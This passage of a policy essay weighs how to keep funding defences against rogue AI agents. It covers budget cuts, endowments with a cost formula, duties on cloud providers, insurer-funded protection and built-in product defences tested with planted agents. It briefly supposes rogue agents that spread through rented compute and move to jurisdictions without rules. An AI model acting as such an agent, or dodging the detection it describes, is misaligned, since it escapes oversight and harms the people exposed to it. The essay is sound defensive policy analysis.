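Automation could make a defence less vulnerable to human fatigue, but it does little to protect the budget. A legislator can cancel a software contract as easily as an inspection programme, and perhaps more easily, because few people would lose their jobs. The defence's low visibility also makes it easier to cut. But cutting a cheaper defence saves less money, so governments have less reason to do it. Nobody has compared how often governments cut automated and human programmes, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

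An endowment would remove the need for annual approval. If costs rise every year, the sum required is:

endowment = first year's cost / (rate of return − rate of cost growth)

A defence that costs $10 million a year needs an endowment of $250 million at a 4 per cent return if its costs stay level, but $500 million if they grow by 2 per cent a year and $1 billion if they grow by 3 per cent. If costs grow as fast as the return, no endowment is large enough to last for ever. This is a concern for a defence that must match improving AI, although falling computing prices would push its costs down. Trustees can also neglect a threat that seems to have gone.

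Governments could require companies that sell computing power to look for rogue agents at their own expense, so the work would not need a yearly grant. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 already obliges cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most important firms. Cloud providers are also well placed to see who is using their expensive processors. But a regulator would still need staff to check compliance, companies would lobby to relax the rule during quiet years, and agents could move to providers in countries without such a rule.

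Insurers could require customers to run a defence and charge more to those who refused. They have paid for common protection before, funding London's main fire brigade from 1833. A huge fire in 1861 persuaded them that they could no longer afford it, and a public brigade replaced it in 1866. Insurance is particularly weak against suppressed threats because premiums tend to follow recent losses. After years without an attack, customers would look for cheaper policies with fewer conditions. An insurer also has little reason to prevent harm to people it does not cover, and they would suffer much of the damage from a spreading AI.

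Defences built into ordinary products look more durable. Automatic updates, Microsoft's macro block and short-lived credentials all stay on until somebody decides to turn them off. They work better against well-understood weaknesses than new ones and, like detection rules, they weaken as people add exceptions. A law could therefore require both built-in protection and regular tests with planted agents, so that a provider whose defences had weakened would fail an inspection before a real population of agents began to grow.
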